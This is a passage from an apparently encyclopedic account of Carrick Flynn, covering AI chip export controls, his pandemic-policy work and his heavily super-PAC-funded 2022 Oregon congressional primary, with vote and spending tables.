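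Companies adapted quickly. Nvidia slowed the rate at which its chips exchanged data to bring them under the legal limit, and in October 2023 the department rewrote the limit to cover those chips. It also added more equipment to the controls and extended licensing requirements to over 40 countries from which chips might reach China. The AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 set terms for the spread of AI technology through most of the world, but the Trump administration dropped it that May. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* points out, as Flynn had in 2020, that allies still controlled essential parts of the supply chain, which limited what the United States could achieve alone.

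Chinese companies also found that they could rent chips abroad instead of importing them. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* describes this gap and the Remote Access Security Act, a bipartisan bill meant to close it by restricting remote access to advanced AI chips. Like the end-use and end-user controls Flynn favoured, the bill would govern how people use chips, not only where companies ship them.

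Flynn had hoped that export controls would stay precisely targeted. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of the Western controls on technology for the Soviet bloc, finds that such regimes grow over time, which weakens enforcement and tempts allies to leave. American policy has since also become harder to predict. In *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft*, Esposito and Sergi (2026) describe Congress, the White House and the chip industry pushing for different policies.

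### The pandemic plan

Flynn moved back to Oregon when the pandemic hit in 2020 and switched from AI research to pandemic prevention. His disclosure lists Open Philanthropy, CSET's main funder, as his employer for pandemic prevention research in 2020 and shows $43,347.50 from it for contract work in 2021. VanderHart says Flynn began studying pandemics in 2015, but all five of Flynn's Georgetown publications are about AI and chips.

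Flynn says that in early 2021 he helped draft a report whose ideas reached the White House. Politico linked the report to his job at Georgetown, but by his own sworn account he had left that job months earlier. He more likely worked on the report under his contract with Open Philanthropy. Neither the report nor its other authors have been identified.

In September 2021 the White House published its American Pandemic Preparedness Plan, a $65.3 billion proposal to develop vaccines, treatments and tests much faster in the next outbreak. Congress never funded it. VanderHart writes that Flynn helped write a policy that went into a White House proposal, and that the plan was then "stripped out" of the bipartisan infrastructure bill. The Senate had already passed that bill on 10 August, so this account better fits President Biden's infrastructure proposal of March 2021, which included $30 billion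 for pandemic preparedness that negotiators later dropped. Flynn may have contributed to the ideas behind both proposals.

No source independent of Flynn confirms his part in either. VanderHart states it as fact but cites no official or co-author. Snyder-Beattie, his former boss at Oxford, was well placed to know, since he ran Open Philanthropy's grants for pandemic preparedness. He endorsed Flynn in *The best $5,800 I’ve ever donated (to pandemic prevention)* (2022), but he was asking readers for campaign donations. The payments from Open Philanthropy make it plausible that Flynn worked on such a report, but they don't show how much of it he wrote or whether anyone in the White House used his part.

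Flynn also says he marked up draft bills for congressional staffers. This is ordinary work for a policy specialist, and staffers rarely credit outsiders who comment on a draft, so the lack of records is only slight evidence against his claim. He told VanderHart that Congress's failure to fund the plan was "insanity", and gave it as a main reason for running for Congress.

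## The 2022 Democratic primary in Oregon's 6th District

Oregon gained a sixth seat in the House of Representatives after the 2020 census. The new district takes in Yamhill and Polk counties, the cities of Salem and Woodburn, and suburbs south-west of Portland, according to *Andrea Salinas wins Democratic primary for new Oregon congressional district* (Stites and Brynelson, 2022). Vernonia lies outside it, but Flynn was living in McMinnville, in Yamhill County. About 21 per cent of residents were Latino, the highest share in the state, according to *Bitter feuds and crypto ties*, an NPR report carried by Michigan Public. The Hill reported that the area would have favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 55 per cent to 42, so the Democratic nominee would start the general election ahead.

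Nine Democrats ran. Andrea Salinas, a state representative, had worked for Senator Harry Reid and two members of the House. The governor, the largest unions and the main environmental groups supported her. Her rivals included Teresa Alonso Leon, also a state representative; Loretta Smith, a former county commissioner; Kathleen Harder, a physician who had chaired the state medical board; Matt West, an Intel engineer; and Cody Reynolds, an Army veteran and cryptocurrency investor. Flynn had never run for office. Casey Kulla, a Yamhill County commissioner who took Flynn on a tour of the area, told The Hill that he greeted Flynn with "You are a real person!"

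### What he ran on

Flynn announced his candidacy on 1 February 2022. He cited Congress's failure to fund the pandemic plan as one reason for running. He also told VanderHart that very poor, rural Oregonians rarely have anyone like themselves in office, and that having escaped that life by luck, he felt "obligated to speak from that perspective".

The campaign listed seven issues in its Ballotpedia survey, starting with economic growth, jobs and fixing Congress, followed by pandemics, clean energy, abortion rights and equality. AI was not among them and appeared only in the biography, as the subject of a centre Flynn had co-founded. The promise closest to his research was that Oregon would make "the most sophisticated pieces of technology in the world", which presumably meant semiconductors, given the state's large chip industry. His 2017 essay had recommended electoral politics to people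 worried about advanced AI, but he did not present that concern to voters as a reason to elect him.

Even pandemics were less prominent in Oregon than in appeals to donors elsewhere. VanderHart found them well down the campaign website, below technology jobs, health care and bipartisanship. The super PAC's advertisements presented Flynn as a friend to seniors and a creator of jobs. In February, Snyder-Beattie cited Flynn's commitment to preventing pandemics in asking effective altruists to give the legal maximum of $5,800, half for the primary and half for the general election.

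Snyder-Beattie supported the request with a calculation. The campaign wanted $1 million for the primary. Having the money at once would save Flynn at least 250 hours of calling donors, which Snyder-Beattie guessed would raise Flynn's chance of winning by more than two percentage points. On that estimate, the donations would be worthwhile if a victory was worth over $50 million. Snyder-Beattie thought it easily was, since even a 1-in-500 chance of getting something like the $65 billion pandemic plan through Congress would be worth about $130 million in expected spending.

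The arithmetic is sound, but both probabilities were guesses, and the first was based on the assumption that Flynn mainly lacked time. Readers who commented on the appeal put his chance of winning at from about 5 to 50 per cent.

### The money

Flynn's own campaign raised $1,147,786, most of it by the end of March, according to ProPublica's *Carrick Flynn For Oregon*. Protect Our Future, a super PAC funded mostly by Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, spent ten times as much. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on an election but may not coordinate with a candidate. In April, Axios' *Pelosi PAC blasted for meddling in Oregon primary* (2022) reported that the group had pledged $10 million for all the 2022 elections, but it ended up spending more than that on Flynn alone.

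The dated payments in ProPublica's *Protect Our Future Pac Independent Expenditures* add up to $1.4 million in support of Flynn on 22 February, $4.9 million by 6 April, $8.6 million by the end of April and $10.5 million by 13 May. Of that total, $5.8 million went to television time. Jaquiss's *Independent Expenditures for Congressional Candidate Carrick Flynn Approach $6 Million* gives a higher figure for early April, $5.8 million, which seems to include about $847,000 that a second group, Justice Unites Us, had paid for door-to-door canvassers.

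| Spender | Amount in the primary | Where the money came from |
|---|---|---|
| Protect Our Future, for Flynn | $10,452,690 | Mostly Bankman-Fried |
| Protect Our Future, against Salinas | $935,705 | Mostly Bankman-Fried |
| House Majority PAC, for Flynn | $939,477 | Various donors, including $6 million from Bankman-Fried in April |
| Justice Unites Us, for Flynn | About $846,000 | Protect Our Future |
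| Flynn's own campaign | $1,147,786 | Individual donors, nearly all outside Oregon |

Justice Unites Us described itself as a group supporting Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders in politics, yet Flynn, who is white, was the only candidate it spent money on. Because it began spending in April, it did not have to name its donors until 20 May, three days after the primary. It then named a health care group that knew nothing about the donation. After reporters asked, it corrected the donor's name to Protect Our Future and called the mistake a "typo", according to Willamette Week's *Three Political Action Committees Supporting Democratic Candidate Carrick Flynn Are All Backed* (2022).

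Protect Our Future spent $11.39 million, or about $870 for each vote Flynn received. Excluding its attacks on Salinas, it spent $800 per vote. Counting everything in the table, Flynn's side spent about $1,100 per vote.

### The charges against him

Reynolds told NPR that democracy would be "dead" if Flynn won. Reynolds had a stake in the race, since he was spending $2.7 million on his own campaign, and much of the fortune behind it also came from cryptocurrency. But many people in the district wondered what Bankman-Fried wanted. Flynn replied that he had no interest in cryptocurrency, had not studied it and had no policy for it. He thought his backers simply wanted to prevent pandemics. Bankman-Fried gave NPR the same explanation: "Pandemics are bad; preventing them is good!"

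Some evidence supports this. Protect Our Future announced from the start that it would support candidates who took pandemics seriously, and nothing Flynn said in the campaign favoured the cryptocurrency industry. Yet Bankman-Fried also wanted things from Congress. He testified to a House committee about cryptocurrency regulation five days before the primary, and he had given $2 million to a PAC backed by the industry, according to Willamette Week's *Where Else Sam Bankman-Fried Has Scattered His Cryptocurrency Fortune* (2022). An opinion article in The Washington Times (2022) later called the donations "run-of-the-mill influence". Flynn's indifference to cryptocurrency did not fully remove the worry, because a congressman who owes his seat to one donor has reason to listen to that donor on any subject.

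Flynn answered badly when Willamette Week asked whether it was democratic for one man's money to put him at the top of the polls. He said that his message was resonating and that he rejected the premise. In the same interview, he called campaign finance "a bad system" and said he would gladly help reform it.

#### The Bankman-Fried brothers

Flynn said he had never been in contact with Sam Bankman-Fried. However, he had known Sam's younger brother Gabe since at least 2019. Gabe ran Guarding Against Pandemics, an advocacy group that Sam helped fund and that endorsed Flynn. Michael Sadowsky, the president of Protect Our Future, gave money to Flynn's campaign and listed Gabe's group as his employer. The brothers' parents each gave the campaign the maximum contribution.

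VanderHart also found that Flynn's wife and Sam Bankman-Fried had worked for the Centre for Effective Altruism in the same period, 2017 to 2018, she in Britain and he in the United States. Flynn said he had not known of the overlap and did not think the two had ever spoken.

None of this contradicts his denial, but it does show that the super PAC could have learned about Flynn without a meeting between him and Sam. Asked whether he and Gabe had discussed a run for Congress beforehand, Flynn told Willamette Week that he had "talked to basically everyone", which is closer to a yes than a no. Federal law does not stop a future candidate from talking to a donor's brother, though it restricts coordination over a campaign's spending.

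West's campaign believed that Flynn's campaign and Protect Our Future had coordinated. It pointed out that Protect Our Future had sent an advertisement to television stations on 17 February, the same day that Flynn's campaign posted a video containing some of the same footage. West's campaign manager sent a complaint to the Federal Election Commission on 1 March, according to Willamette Week's *Congressional Campaign Alleges Super PAC and Democratic Candidate for Oregon’s New Seat* (2022). Flynn's campaign replied that a 58-second video with the relevant shots had been public on YouTube since 4 February, and provided viewing statistics as evidence. Sadowsky said Protect Our Future had used only public material.

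That is a good answer to the argument from timing, which was the only evidence West offered. The campaign had also put a page of photographs and video on its website, where any outside group could take them without asking. How the commission resolved the complaint is unclear.

#### House Majority PAC

On 11 April Flynn's rivals learned that House Majority PAC, a super PAC close to House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, was buying nearly $1 million of advertising for him. The group exists to help Democrats beat Republicans and seldom takes sides in a primary. Six of the other candidates condemned the purchase in a joint statement, reported that night in *National Democrats appear to be picking a favorite in Oregon’s new congressional district* (VanderHart, 2022). Salinas, Smith and Alonso Leon are all women of colour with experience in public office, and Smith said that national Democrats were taking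 Black women for granted. The campaign arm of the Congressional Hispanic Caucus, which was spending about as much for Salinas, also protested, as did Jeff Merkley, one of Oregon's US senators.

House Majority PAC said only that supporting Flynn was a step towards keeping the House. Flynn's spokesman, Christian Sinderman, acknowledged that Flynn was a white man running in a diverse district but said that he brought the experience of growing up poor and working in poor countries. The campaign said it had not known about the advertisements in advance.

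Rivals suspected at the time that Bankman-Fried had paid for House Majority PAC's support for Flynn. After the primary, Monahan (2022) reported in *Nancy Pelosi’s House Majority PAC Received $6 Million From Crypto Billionaire* that Bankman-Fried gave the group $6 million on 4 April, a week before its support for Flynn became public. His gift made up most of the $9.8 million it raised that month. Nobody has produced evidence of a bargain, but the group never explained why it thought a first-time candidate was the Democrats' best hope in a seat where an experienced legislator was running.

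#### Votes and owls

Willamette Week reported that Flynn had voted in two of the 30 elections open to him since 2008, the general elections of 2008 and 2016. His campaign manager, Avital Balwit, replied that he had spent many years abroad and had just voted in a county recall election. His time abroad does not fully explain the record, because Oregon mails ballots to overseas voters and Flynn voted in 2016 while working at Oxford. He had also moved back to Oregon before the November 2020 election, in which he did not vote.

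The other dispute concerned the northern spotted owl, whose protection led to heavy cuts in logging in the 1990s. On a podcast, Flynn criticized what this had done to towns like Vernonia and expressed sympathy for Timber Unity, a movement of loggers and truckers opposed to environmental regulation. Several environmental groups rebuked him. Flynn told Willamette Week that he was "emphatically not" a supporter of Timber Unity, that people had misreported the podcast, and that he only wanted the government to cushion communities from sudden economic change. Sinderman told NPR that Flynn had misspoken, which is hard to square with Flynn's claim that he was misreported.

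### The result

Salinas won easily on 17 May, and Flynn conceded before 10 p.m. The table lists the seven candidates who received more than 1 per cent of the vote. The campaign receipts come from ProPublica's *Oregon's 6th District House Race*, except for Salinas's figure, which she gave Jaquiss.

| Candidate | Votes | Share | Raised by own campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrea Salinas | 26,101 | 36.8% | Under $0.6 million by early April |
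| Carrick Flynn | 13,052 | 18.4% | $1.15 million |
| Cody Reynolds | 7,951 | 11.2% | $2.71 million |
| Loretta Smith | 7,064 | 10.0% | $0.36 million |
| Matt West | 5,658 | 8.0% | $1.34 million |
| Kathleen Harder | 5,510 | 7.8% | $0.48 million |
| Teresa Alonso Leon | 4,626 | 6.5% | $0.11 million |

The margin surprised people. A week before the primary, Salinas had told NPR that her own polling put her four points ahead, which she called a statistical tie. Protect Our Future then spent $935,705 attacking her before the vote, the only money it spent against any candidate that year.

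### Why he lost

Effective altruists began explaining the defeat within hours. *Some potential lessons from Carrick's congressional bid*, posted on the EA Forum, blamed weaknesses that a future candidate could fix: Flynn had no local allies, had only recently returned to Oregon, had little practice talking like a politician and had barely voted. The post argued that he would probably have won if he had first served a term in local office. It also argued that the amount of money had not been the problem, because Bankman-Fried gave several other candidates one or two million dollars' worth of help, and most of them were winning even though opponents also called them tools of cryptocurrency.

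Unlike Flynn, those candidates had political records, and they received a fraction of the money he did. Either difference, or both together, could explain why voters accepted them.

Carol Greenough, a Democratic organiser in the district whose group had hosted a forum with Flynn, told the same readers that they had little idea how the campaign looked there. Voters sometimes saw three of his advertisements in an hour of television and still could not say what he had done. People came to Greenough puzzled by his website's claim that he had "directed a billion dollars to health programs to save children's lives". The claim referred to the Bihar case and was much stronger than the version in Flynn's own earlier biography.

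Greenough thought Flynn also seemed less engaged than his rivals. For example, in the month when a leaked draft showed that the Supreme Court was about to overturn *Roe v. Wade*, Flynn said he would defend abortion rights but didn't say how. In the last weeks of the race, he told Willamette Week that he had knocked on fewer than 500 doors. Greenough counted fewer than ten donations to Flynn from Oregonians outside his family, compared with more than 750 to Salinas.

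Greenough was a committed supporter of Salinas and gave more to her campaign than to any previous one. But anyone can check the donor count in federal filings, and the complaint about the website is specific. Greenough's claim that Flynn would have lost by more in a smaller field is also plausible. Salinas, Smith and Alonso Leon together won 53 per cent of the vote, and many of those voters wanted a representative with experience in office, which Flynn did not have.

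A third explanation is that money helps a primary candidate only up to a point. The political scientist Adam Bonica found in 2017 that early fundraising strongly predicts who wins contested primaries. *Early spending research and Carrick Flynn*, another EA Forum post, applied the finding to Oregon. Flynn had about 90 per cent of the money, counting outside spending for him and Salinas, which on Bonica's curve should have given him roughly an 85 per cent chance of winning. The post suggested that early money helps by keeping a candidate in the race and attracting professional organisations, for which "a little seed money" is enough, so another ten million dollars may do nothing or even do harm.

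Another reading is that the calculation used the wrong money. Donations to a campaign help to predict the winner partly because people give to candidates they like and expect to win. Bankman-Fried's millions were not evidence of that kind of support in Oregon. Flynn's own campaign raised about a sixth of the total raised by all the campaigns, which would not have made him the favourite. Richard Clucas, a political scientist at Portland State University, told NPR before the vote that money "can buy name recognition". It evidently did so for Flynn, who finished second of nine candidates although almost nobody in the district had heard of him in January.

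The defeat also started a debate over whether effective altruists should run for office. *EA shouldn't try to exercise direct political power* argued that they would do better to influence politicians already in office. Greenough agreed, and reported that Salinas would welcome advice on pandemic legislation from Flynn or other experts.

Kaufman (2026), in *Coming around to political donations*, recalls that he and his wife gave to Flynn because of Flynn's work on pandemics, and writes that Flynn lost "not for lack of funding". Kaufman now checks early whether a candidate appeals to voters, and considers an earlier win in a local election the best sign of this. That was one reason he later gave to Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress. He now plans to make political donations his main form of giving, because legal limits on donations stop rich donors from filling the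 gap themselves.

### After the primary

Flynn congratulated Salinas and offered to help her. That autumn he gave her campaign $2,900, the most the law allowed, and urged others to do the same. He wrote on Twitter that he had earned less than $45,000 the year before, consistent with the income he had reported to the Clerk of the House. House Majority PAC, which had opposed Salinas in the spring, spent $1.5 million on the general election. On 8 November Salinas beat the Republican, Mike Erickson, by 147,156 votes to 139,946.

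FTX went bankrupt three days later. In November 2023, a New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud after prosecutors showed that he had used customers' deposits for political donations, among other things. Prosecutors charged five executives of his companies, but Flynn was not accused of anything.

None of these accounts of the race covers what work Flynn has done since 2022.
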